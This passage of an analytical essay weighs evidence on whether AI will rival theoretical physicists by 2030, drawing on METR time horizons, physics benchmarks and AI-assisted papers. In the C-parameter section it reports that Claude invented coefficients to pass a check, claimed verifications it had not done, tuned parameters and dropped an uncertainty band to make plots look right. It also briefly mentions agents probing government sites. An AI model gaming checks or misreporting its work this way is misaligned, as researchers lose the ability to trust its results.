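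But the price of a given result is falling. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, which outperformed GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Cost is therefore a poor reason to expect progress to stop, although it could still limit which physicists can use the best systems.

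Companies or governments might also slow development deliberately. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after its agents probed US government sites. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months. Pauses of that length hardly affect a forecast for 2030. A halt of several years would matter, but the trend in capabilities can't show whether one is coming.

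### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could instead accelerate if AI systems take over the research that improves them. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 to find out whether this had begun. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor.) METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

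Part of the evidence was a series of test scores for Anthropic's models, including three it had not released. Around October 2025, the scores began rising about twice as fast. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. It thought that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted so long.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos instead of a lasting change of pace. In METR's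 favour, he says its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking for one.

OpenAI's evidence is just as mixed. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI considers GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. Yet the same staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people. One still trusted his own sense of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure he would keep that advantage for long.

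METR's finding of a twofold speed-up does not justify halving the waiting times in the extrapolation, because the doubling time of 3.6 months already includes whatever help AI was giving its developers by autumn 2026. The waiting times would shrink only if the speed-up kept growing. The finding also covers only easily measured tasks, so it may reflect faster progress in abilities that AI already had, while taste improves slowly.

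### From software to physics

METR's tasks differ from research in ways that favour AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, takes several of these differences from METR's own account. Every task can be scored automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce and few tasks penalise mistakes. Lee adds that in a real workplace it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well. A theorist's work is more like the workplace Lee describes than like METR's tests, except during the calculation itself.

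Another objection is that the trend is measured at too low a level of reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar and would like to see the curves at 95 or 99%. METR estimates that Mythos Preview succeeds 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 3.1-hour tasks. A curve through those two points reaches 99% at about four minutes. This estimate is rough because it extends the curve beyond what the data support, but it shows how far a model that can do a day's work may be from one that a physicist could trust unchecked.

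A low success rate matters less if people can easily recognise a correct answer. If an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task, ten independent attempts give it a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts work well for a computer program with good tests or an integral that a physicist can check numerically, but badly if every attempt contains the same plausible mistake or nobody can tell which of ten papers is right.

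OpenAI's November figures show how well agents do work that its researchers needed done. By autumn, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 29% of those that involved building environments to train and test a model.

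Fitting METR's curve to the four percentages for task length gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The fit uses only two task lengths, which is very little data, but the 16-minute result matches Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon for OpenAI, which he corrected for ambiguous or impossible tasks. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. He calculates that popular estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and that the gap is growing.

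Starting from OpenAI's own work therefore gives later dates. AI would reach 50% success on a 2,000-hour project in early 2030 if the time horizon doubles every four months, or in mid-2032 if it doubles every seven. It would reach 80% success in early 2031 or spring 2034, though both dates assume that the 80% horizon grows much faster than it did in 2026.

Naam makes a strong case against reading METR's horizon as hours of real work, but his argument about the pace of improvement is weaker. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they assigned harder ones, the success rate would understate the progress. The 50% figures also rose at close to METR's pace. Agents became able to complete longer tasks some of the time, but they did not become much more reliable on short ones.

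These figures don't measure judgement, which METR tested separately in its November update. In one exercise, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes both). METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. Of these exercises, designing a useful evaluation is probably the closest to choosing a research question, because the designer has to judge what would be worth knowing.

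Kaplan anticipated the difficulty in his 2025 talk. He said that reinforcement learning was easy to apply to code and mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, but that teaching AI systems "good taste in research" would require much more nuanced rewards, which Anthropic was working on. METR's results suggest that the problem was still unsolved seventeen months later.

The third premise therefore holds much better for some parts of physics than for others. A well-posed calculation resembles the tasks on which AI has improved fastest, and scores on physics tests have risen along with those in mathematics and code. Choosing a question to work on resembles the tasks on which METR found models behind people. Extending the curve gives us reason to believe that the calculation reading will be true by 2030, some reason to believe the same of the project reading, and very little reason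 to believe it of the research reading.

### Past the best humans

A time horizon of 2,000 hours would mean that a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person a year, not that it does them better than that person or a leading physicist such as Witten. METR bases its task times on generally skilled people, and Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. If so, the horizon would have to reach 20,000 hours to match a specialist's year of work. That would add 3.3 doublings and move the dates in the first row of the table from mid-2028 to the second half of 2029 and from spring 2030 to early 2032.

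Kaplan expects AI to overtake human researchers. He said in 2025 that progress in mathematics and theoretical physics can come from thinking alone, so many AI systems working together might achieve in days or weeks what the field achieves in 50 years. Jones's Hex experiment and the history of chess also suggest that AI progress does not stall at the human level. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the world champion.

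But chess programs could learn from the clear result of every game. In physics, Kaplan's picture depends on first solving the problem of taste, because a million copies of one model would share the same blind spots. If the model could not identify which questions were worth years of work, running a million copies would only produce more answers to worse questions.

METR has also compared humans and AI at equal cost, which is closer to what "outperform" means. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% gain.

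Six AI models then had up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast version. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human becomes more cost-effective than the AI, ranged from zero to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better. The pattern is still relevant to a theorist's year of work, because these agents were most competitive on small, cheap improvements. The human contestants also needed money and patience to find good ideas, since most of their time went into ideas that failed.

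### What other forecasters expect

General AI forecasts seem to disagree by decades, partly because their definitions differ. In late July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first requires one system that can pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The second has harder requirements, including assembling a model car. A system could meet either definition without doing any research, and an AI that excelled at physics but could not handle physical objects would fail the second.

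In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed people on when AI would meet a higher standard, being better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 2047. AI could outperform every theorist long before then and still be worse than a good lawyer or therapist. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

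The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, is the most relevant to the extrapolation because it uses METR's scale. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027, according to Naam. Even GPT-6 Astra, reported to complete tasks that take people a working week, falls well short of that. The group has since revised its forecasts, and in April 2026 it put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. One of its later milestones is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That would include theoretical physics, but it is far more than the research reading of the question requires.

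Forecasts by people who work in or near theoretical physics are rarer and less precise. In an abstract for the Imperial College London talk *AI in math and theoretical physics*, Douglas writes that it is difficult to believe general AI will arrive in two or three years, as industry leaders expect, but that people must prepare for the possibility. He thinks systems for autonomous mathematical discovery are likely within a few years.

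*AI-driven research in pure mathematics and theoretical physics* (He, 2024) said that AI would not replace theorists in the near future and was still some way from choosing the right proof strategy for a given conjecture. OpenAI's machine-checked Yang-Mills proof, announced two years later, suggests that the claim about proof strategy was too cautious. But the paper also said that finding an interesting problem is vital and often guided by an almost indefinable intuition. AI's success with proofs is much weaker evidence against this view, because mathematicians had set the Yang-Mills problem long before.

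## How well AI solves physics problems with known answers

The calculation reading is the easiest of the four to test. Physicists write a set of problems, called a benchmark, work out the answers and count how many an AI gets right. In early 2025 the best models failed most of the research-level problems in one physics benchmark, and in October 2026 an agent solved 49 of 50 in another. Better AI explains only part of that rise, because some early benchmarks contained serious errors.

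### Low scores in the early tests

TPBench, released in February 2025, has 57 problems in high-energy theory and cosmology, ranging from undergraduate exercises to research level. Models at the time failed to solve most of the research-level problems. CritPt followed in September. According to *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), its challenges are self-contained, resemble problems a mentor would give a junior researcher, and include smaller checkpoints that show where a model goes wrong. At first, the best model working without tools solved about one in twenty of the challenges.

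*PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, spring 2026) tries to get closer to real research. It turns 100 recent papers from *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, into tasks with several parts, developed with more than ten specialists. Each task gives the motivation and the goal, but the model must work out the method. The models could run code but could not search the web, where they might have found the original paper. GPT-5 marked the final answers and the intermediate steps, for a maximum of 100 points.

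Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, at 44 points. Models could earn points for part of a task, so this does not mean it solved 44% of the tasks. For most models, about half of the errors came from choosing the wrong formula or physical model, and 20 to 30% came from slips in algebra or arithmetic. If GPT-5's marking was fair, the models' main weakness that spring was their knowledge of physics.

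### Errors in the tests themselves

Many physicists who used the same models in their own work found them better than their low scores indicated. Ansari, Sun and colleagues, most of them at Yale, therefore checked six physics benchmarks by hand in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). The six included CritPt but not TPBench or PRL-Bench.

For four of the six, they collected 250 questions on which the grading software had rejected the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers found that the question or its official answer was faulty in 143 cases. In another 95, the model's answer was correct and the grader had failed to recognise it. Only 12 cases were genuine physics errors on a sound question. (With CritPt and a benchmark in condensed matter theory, which the reviewers checked differently, the total is 19 out of 308.)

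Some of the faults in the questions and grading were basic. In a problem about a rope holding three balls together, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The official answer was √6P/18, which is the same value, but the grader gave no credit. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector, without giving the electron's speed or the distance.

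The model probably made more than the 12 mistakes attributed to it. When a question was faulty, the reviewers recorded only the fault, so the model may also have reasoned badly in some of those 143 cases. The reviewers also did not check answers that the graders had accepted, so they would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong answer key. The labels also depended on judgement. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56. In 22 of these, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not, and a third had to decide.

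The result for CritPt is the easiest to misread. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had given GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%, and after the audit its score was 94.4%. But the lower figure is the average share of correct answers over five attempts at each challenge, or mean@5. The higher one is pass@4, the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in four attempts. If a model has the same chance p of solving every challenge on every attempt, its expected scores over four attempts are

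mean@4 = p

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

Pass@4 can make a model that is right half the time look almost perfect, because it counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts is correct. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of being correct, the expected pass@4 score is 94%, while mean@4, the average accuracy over the four attempts, is 50%.

The fairer comparison is with the model's mean@4 of 87.5% after the audit. Even so, the tests before and after the audit were different. Ansari and colleagues found specialists for only 56 of the 70 challenges, reworded 19 of those and dropped two that they could not repair. CritPt's official answers are secret, so for each challenge one reviewer worked out a new answer, sometimes with help from AI, and a different grader compared the model's answers with it.

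Leaving out 16 of the 70 challenges cannot explain the whole rise. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 16, its 87.5% average on the other 54 would still work out to 67.5% on the full set, about twice the original score. Rewording also made little difference, because the model already averaged 82.6% on the 56 challenges in their original form. Most of the rise must come from differences in the answers, the grading or the way the model was run, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed while the official answers stay secret. Anthropic also had experts correct CritPt, and its own Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4%.

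GPT-5.6 Sol did make mistakes on sound questions. In one, a projectile explodes in flight and its fragments land at different times. In all four attempts, the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points, although the rule holds only for positions at a single instant. Lu and colleagues warn of this kind of mistake. In another question, the model correctly found three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

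### Fifty unpublished problems

A few weeks after the audit, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reported the hardest test so far of the calculation reading. More than thirty physicists contributed 50 problems whose answers, as far as the organisers knew, had never been made public. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. The problems range from viruses that infect bacteria to quantum materials, particle physics and black holes, and the organisers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

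Contributors were asked for the hardest problems they could think of, with answers that were easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Problems were kept even if an AI could solve them. Some came from unpublished research notes. More often, a contributor changed a problem from one of their own papers enough to give it a new answer. Supervisors often set exercises like these for new graduate students, and the results sometimes become minor papers.

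In the rope problem, the grader had to recognise two forms of the same expression. To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, the organisers turned the answers into numbers. For example, one physicist had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The organisers added values such as the axion's mass and speed and the solid's refractive index, so that an agent had to give the rate as a number.

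Each agent worked from a single prompt, without hints, on a small virtual computer. It usually had up to eight hours per problem. The organisers ran every agent once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
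| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

The costs are based on pay-per-use list prices, but the organisers ran GLM on a subscription, which cost $180 for both rounds.

### The Page time of a black string

One problem came from Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru who helped organise the test. It concerns the Page time of a black string in a model that physicists use to study whether black holes destroy information.

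Black holes slowly give off radiation, as Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s. The radiation is entangled with the black hole, meaning the two share quantum correlations, and physicists measure the amount of entanglement by an entropy. This entropy grows at first, but if no information is lost, it must eventually stop growing. The moment it stops is called the Page time, after the physicist Don Page.

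A black string is a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. Raju's is in a four-dimensional, negatively curved spacetime, known as AdS₄, which confines radiation like a box. Two sheets called branes, each tilted by π/10 (18 degrees) from the vertical, bound the space and meet at its edge in a line called the defect. In such models, the entropy is proportional to the area of the smallest surface that satisfies certain conditions:

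S(t) = min[A₁(t), A₂] / 4G

G is Newton's constant, in units where the speed of light and the quantum constant ħ are 1. A₁ is the area of a surface that runs from the defect, through the black string's horizon, to a matching defect on the other side. A₁ grows with time because the space behind the horizon stretches. A₂ is the area of a surface from the defect to a brane, and it stays constant. A₁ starts out smaller than A₂, and the entropy grows until A₁ reaches A₂, at the Page time. After that the entropy is constant.

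In 2020, Raju, Andreas Karch, Lisa Randall and others solved a similar problem in five dimensions. To solve the new one, a physicist would find that paper, rewrite its equations for four dimensions, and solve them on a computer. The equations break down at both ends of each surface, so the physicist has to start from an approximate solution near one end and guess an unknown value there. They then trace the surface to the other end and adjust the guess until the surface meets that end correctly. Raju needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern AI agents, the few other people able to do it would have needed several days.

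Astra and Opus solved the problem with and without web search. Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek failed both times. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas from the 2020 paper unchanged. Without it, all three calculated the lengths of the shortest curves when they needed the smallest areas. Lengths would have been right in a spacetime with one dimension fewer. These mistakes give a definite number that looks like an answer, but an expert would have noticed them at once.

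### How much a score of 49 out of 50 can prove

Luck can considerably affect an agent's score on a single run of 50 problems. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 89% to 99.9% for an agent that gets 49 right, and about 81% to 98% for one that gets 46 right. An agent with a true success rate below 89% would get 49 or more right less than 2.5% of the time.

Astra's lead over Opus is weak evidence that Astra is better. With web search, Astra solved three problems that Opus missed, and Opus solved none that Astra missed. If the two were equally good, the same agent would solve all three such problems a quarter of the time by chance. The gap between these two and the other three agents is much too large to be due to chance.

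The intervals also assume that the problems are independent, but some are linked. GLM made a sign error early in a chain of four problems about the electrons in atoms and solids, and got all four wrong. Without web search, it avoided the error and solved all four, which explains most of its odd improvement offline.

Astra's $116 comes to about $2.30 per problem, far less than a specialist earns in a day, so cost is hardly a limit for problems of this size. The test easily meets the limits on time and money that are reasonable for the calculation reading. It is weaker on the requirement that experts work out and check the answers beforehand.

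### The corrected answer key

Astra originally scored just under 90%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. When Raju and his colleagues showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its output identified errors in the human solutions instead. The experts checked their work again, found subtle errors and corrected the key, which raised Astra's score to 49. Karch admitted that one of the errors was his. The difference between the two scores implies that there were about five errors in all.

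The organisers also accepted more than one answer to a few problems that did not specify a convention. The changes to the key were reasonable, but they could only raise Astra's score, because the paper describes rechecking only the problems where Astra and the key disagreed. That recheck would have missed any mistake that Astra and an expert both made.

Such cases are probably rare. Most answers are long decimals or lists of numbers, so two people who make unrelated mistakes will almost never get the same wrong answer. Astra and an expert could still make the same mistake if both relied on the same faulty formula in the literature, or if the expert had used AI to solve the problem, as some did. Opus provides a partial check, because it also matched the key on 46 of the 49 problems that Astra solved with web search. For any of those 46 answers to be wrong, an expert and two models from different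 companies would all have to have made the same error. Even if three of Astra's accepted answers were wrong, its score would be 92%.

The corrections also provide the test's closest comparison with human experts, since no specialist attempted the problems under the same conditions as the agents. Judged by the final answer key, the experts who wrote the problems got about five answers wrong, and Astra missed one. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who may have checked these problems less carefully than they would check a paper. Chandra and colleagues write that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. That is a fair reading of the evidence for calculations that take a specialist about a day. If the report's question is about such calculations, the answer is probably already yes.

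The test is a poorer measure of how fast AI reached this level. Understanding AI also reports that Raju gave preliminary results in September, when leading models solved about 60% of the problems. The score rose to 98% within weeks, but that rise reflects a completed set of problems and a corrected answer key as well as a newer model.

### What the agents already knew

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the answers or close variants of them, a problem known as contamination. The organisers kept their answers off the web and asked contributors to delay publishing them. One solution appeared in a paper, but only after the test runs had ended. The organisers cannot rule out leaks, because some contributors had already entered their problems into an AI company's system to solve them.

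Many of the problems are altered versions of published ones, so a model may well have seen the original calculation in training. Reusing that calculation unchanged would not give the right answer, as when Gemini and GLM applied five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional black string. The test therefore measures how well an agent can adapt known methods, not whether it could have invented them.

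The agents evidently remember a great deal of physics, since the five together solved 174 problems out of a possible 250 without web search and 177 with it. One problem was to find the two lowest frequencies at which a certain field can vibrate around a string-theory model of a black hole. The prompt identifies the model by its 2016 paper and uses that paper's symbols without explaining them, so a person would have to look up the paper even to understand the question. Astra and Opus solved the problem without web search.

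Recalling the literature is a legitimate way for an AI to solve physics problems, since theorists do it too. An AI that remembers formulas from every subfield has an advantage over a specialist in one, but this advantage will matter less on problems for which the literature has no method.

### The problem no agent solved

Astra's one failure with web search was on a problem that runs backwards. The agent sees a curve and has to find a differential equation that produces it, with no more than five terms, round coefficients and no derivative of order higher than one. The contributor had drawn the curve from this equation:

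f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which extend taking a derivative once or twice to taking it a fifth or a third of a time. The term f(t − 1) is a delay, so the current rate of change depends on the value one unit of time ago. Many physicists would not expect a "differential equation" to include either, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem might seem unfair. They would have accepted any equation that gave a good visual fit.

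They kept it because researchers sometimes start from imprecise data and have to relax their assumptions to explain the data. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it did not search thoroughly enough to find the numbers. One trick question is too little evidence of a general weakness, but this problem comes closest in the set to building a theory from data, and all five agents failed it both times.

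### What such tests leave out

Chandra and colleagues point out that a test like TheoPhysEval begins with the calculation, which physicists reach only late in their work. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. In the organisers' experience, current agents are not good at changing direction like this and lack physicists' taste in problems. The organisers say they cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

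The need for a checkable answer also affects which areas of physics the test covers. Quantum field theory supplied seven of the 50 problems, more than any other area, partly because it has more hard calculations with definite results than other fields do. Since the grader checks only the final number, an agent could pass with a faulty argument, unlike in First Proof, a similar mathematics test in which people assess whole proofs.

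Ansari and colleagues gave agents built on GPT models several open problems in theoretical physics, rather than problems with known answers. The agents used the kind of software that had worked for open conjectures in mathematics, but they made much less progress than they had in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

Raju does not plan a second version of TheoPhysEval. He told Understanding AI that physicists had already supplied the hardest well-defined calculations they could. The remaining problems are open research questions, which have no known answers.

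## Research calculations done with AI and by AI

Some physicists began giving AI systems unsolved research questions almost a year before TheoPhysEval appeared. Their results are the best available test of the project reading, under which AI must complete a paper without expert help. In each case it matters who chose the question, who supplied the method and who caught the mistakes. Funding also matters, because AI companies employed, paid or equipped people in most of these projects.

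### The C-parameter paper

Matthew Schwartz based his graduate-school scale for LLMs partly on a paper he produced with Claude Opus 4.5 in the last two weeks of December 2025. He describes the work in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026).

The paper is about the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. If the collision produces three particles, conservation of momentum keeps them in one plane, and C cannot exceed 3/4, so the simplest prediction stops abruptly there. A fourth particle that leaves the plane can raise C above 3/4. The corrections to the simplest prediction contain powers of the logarithm of the distance between C and 3/4, which grow without limit as C approaches 3/4.

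Physicists call this spot a Sudakov shoulder. To get a sensible prediction there, they have to add up the largest logarithms from all the corrections, a method called resummation. They start from a factorisation formula, which splits the collision into parts they can calculate separately, such as narrow jets of particles and low-energy radiation.

Schwartz chose this problem because he was confident that he could solve it himself and check every step. He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from one short prompt, and all of them failed. He then tried to guide Claude through it using only text prompts. He did not allow himself to edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on work by GPT and Gemini models that he had guided in the same way.

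The three models drafted plans, which they merged into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude first went through the stages in about two and a half hours, but skipped half the tasks in the first stage until Schwartz noticed. After three days it had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The equations looked right, and the plots agreed with a computer simulation.

When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the mistakes. In a later plot, Claude was supposed to show an error band that combined three sources of uncertainty. It dropped one because the variations looked too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

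The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, on which every later result depended. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without changing it. It looked natural enough that Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to work out what was wrong, but Claude fixed it after a short instruction to derive the faulty part from first principles.

Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard tests to run, and each one exposed more bugs. Claude ran each test in about five minutes, while a student new to it might have taken two weeks. But Claude sometimes said it had verified a result when it had not, and once it invented coefficients to make a check succeed. GPT and Gemini caught some of Claude's errors, but in a few places all three missed the same terms, and none of them could resolve a stray log(4π). Schwartz credits Claude in his acknowledgements with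 performing all the calculations, which slightly overstates its role because GPT solved the hardest integral.

Claude wrote more than 110 drafts and used 36 million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write. Schwartz estimates that the project, which took two weeks with Claude, would have taken him three to five months alone or one to two years with a second-year student. By that estimate, working with Claude was about 6 to 11 times faster than working alone and 26 to 52 times faster than working with the student. His "tenfold" speed-up is at the high end of the first range. It is also one expert's guess about one project, which he had picked because he knew how to do it.

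Without Schwartz, the result would have been a polished paper with a wrong central formula. So the case counts against the project reading for the models of December 2025, although it shows that an expert could already give them nearly all the labour.

Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, had earlier said that GPT-5 supplied the main idea of the *Physics Letters B* paper on changes to quantum theory that the blogger superposer criticised as science slop. Schwartz could catch Claude's errors before publication because he already understood the calculation, whereas critics objected to Hsu's paper after referees had accepted it. An idea from an AI is harder to check than a calculation, since the expert may not have an answer to compare it with.

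### An exception to a textbook zero

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) reports a formula that one OpenAI model guessed and another proved. The formula describes gluons, which carry the strong force. A gluon's spin points either along its motion or against it, and physicists label these cases plus and minus. An amplitude is "single-minus" if one gluon is minus and all the others are plus, and "tree-level" if it comes from the simplest diagrams, which have no closed loops.

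For more than three gluons, physicists had generally taken single-minus tree amplitudes to be zero. The usual argument has three steps:

1. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which describes its spin. An amplitude is a number, so each polarisation vector in it must be multiplied by another vector, which can be a second polarisation vector or a momentum.
2. Physicists have some freedom in how they write these vectors. In the single-minus case, they can choose them so that the product of any two polarisation vectors is zero. Each one must then be paired with a momentum.
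3. A tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta for n polarisation vectors. There are too few, so every term vanishes.

Guevara and colleagues found the gap in step 2. For two massless particles i and j, the square of their combined momentum splits into two factors:

(pᵢ + pⱼ)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij]

The convenient choice of polarisation vectors requires dividing by ⟨1j⟩, where gluon 1 is the negative-helicity gluon, so it fails when ⟨1j⟩ is zero. In ordinary spacetime, ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] are complex conjugates up to a sign, so they vanish together, and then particles i and j travel in the same direction. In Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two time and two space dimensions, they are independent, so all the ⟨ij⟩ can be zero while the [ij] are not. Guevara and colleagues call such momenta "half-collinear" and show that the amplitude can be nonzero for them.

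No collider could observe gluons in Klein space. The result is interesting for what it shows about the structure of the theory. Guevara and colleagues hope it will explain why the classical equations of a simplified version of the theory have far richer solutions than its few known tree amplitudes suggested.

The physicists worked out the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons. After they had removed some standard factors, only signs remained. If sg₁₂ is +1 or −1 according to the sign of [12], and so on for other pairs, then for three and four gluons

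A₁₂₃ = sg₁₂

A₁₂₃₄ = ½(sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄)

For six gluons the expression already has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro found a pattern in the special case where one minus gluon decays into n − 1 plus gluons. There the long sums collapse into a product of n − 2 factors:

A = ½(sg₂₃ + sg₁,₂) × ½(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃) × … × ½(sgₙ₋₁,ₙ + sg₁,₂…ₙ₋₁)

Here sg₁,₂₃ is the sign of the bracket between gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 and 3. Each factor is +1, −1 or 0, so the amplitude is too.

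GPT-5.2 Pro had only conjectured this formula. An unreleased OpenAI model then proved it in a 12-hour run, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). The physicists spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper. One check used Steven Weinberg's theorem about how an amplitude behaves as one gluon's energy goes to zero. The formula easily satisfies the theorem because its last factor is the one the theorem requires.

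Andrew Strominger of Harvard had chosen the problem. He and his colleagues were stuck on it, but understood it well enough to state it clearly to an AI. His former student Alex Lupsasca, who had moved to OpenAI, invited him to try the company's internal model. Neither expected a breakthrough. Strominger said afterwards that the group might have found a clever trick the next day, or never. Two of the paper's five authors worked for OpenAI. The cost of the work is not public.

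People disagreed about how much of this was new. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had derived a new result in theoretical physics. Krys called the announcement's title rather bold in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*. Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette that the result was the first significant discovery in the field by an AI. Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, described the nonzero amplitude as the main result and thought the paper would have been interesting even without the simplified formula.

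The exception to the rule that single-minus amplitudes are zero was not entirely new either. Physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude exists only for momenta of this kind, and Guevara and colleagues cite an older remark by Witten about where single-minus amplitudes can be nonzero. The AI contributed a compact formula, and its proof, for one special case of a problem that human researchers had opened up. This was still a real contribution, because strong theorists had tried and failed to find such a formula.

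*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), which followed in March, extends the argument to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The counting argument fails there for the same reason, so the paper follows the gluon paper's method. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), a later paper by other theorists, gives a new derivation of why the amplitudes vanish for ordinary momenta and cites the half-collinear results as a special case.

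### A challenge set in advance

The physicists in both projects chose their own problems and published after they succeeded, so nobody can tell how many similar attempts failed. The nine-loop calculation of September 2026 is better evidence because other people had named the target beforehand.

In June, at a conference in honour of Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory at Stanford, the theorist Anastasia Volovich proposed a nine-loop calculation as a benchmark for any "AI takeover". Von Hippel repeated the idea in August, as he recounts in 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field*. His list of benchmarks also included a seven-loop question in a theory of gravity and the next loop in calculations for gravitational waves or particle colliders.

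Physicists can rarely calculate an amplitude exactly, so they expand it in powers of g, the strength of the force:

A = A₀ + g²A₁ + g⁴A₂ + …

The term A_L comes from diagrams with L closed loops. The momentum running around a loop can take any value, so each loop adds an integral over all four momentum components. The number of diagrams also rises steeply with L. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and even the most precise predictions in particle physics use only five, according to IT之家's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录*.

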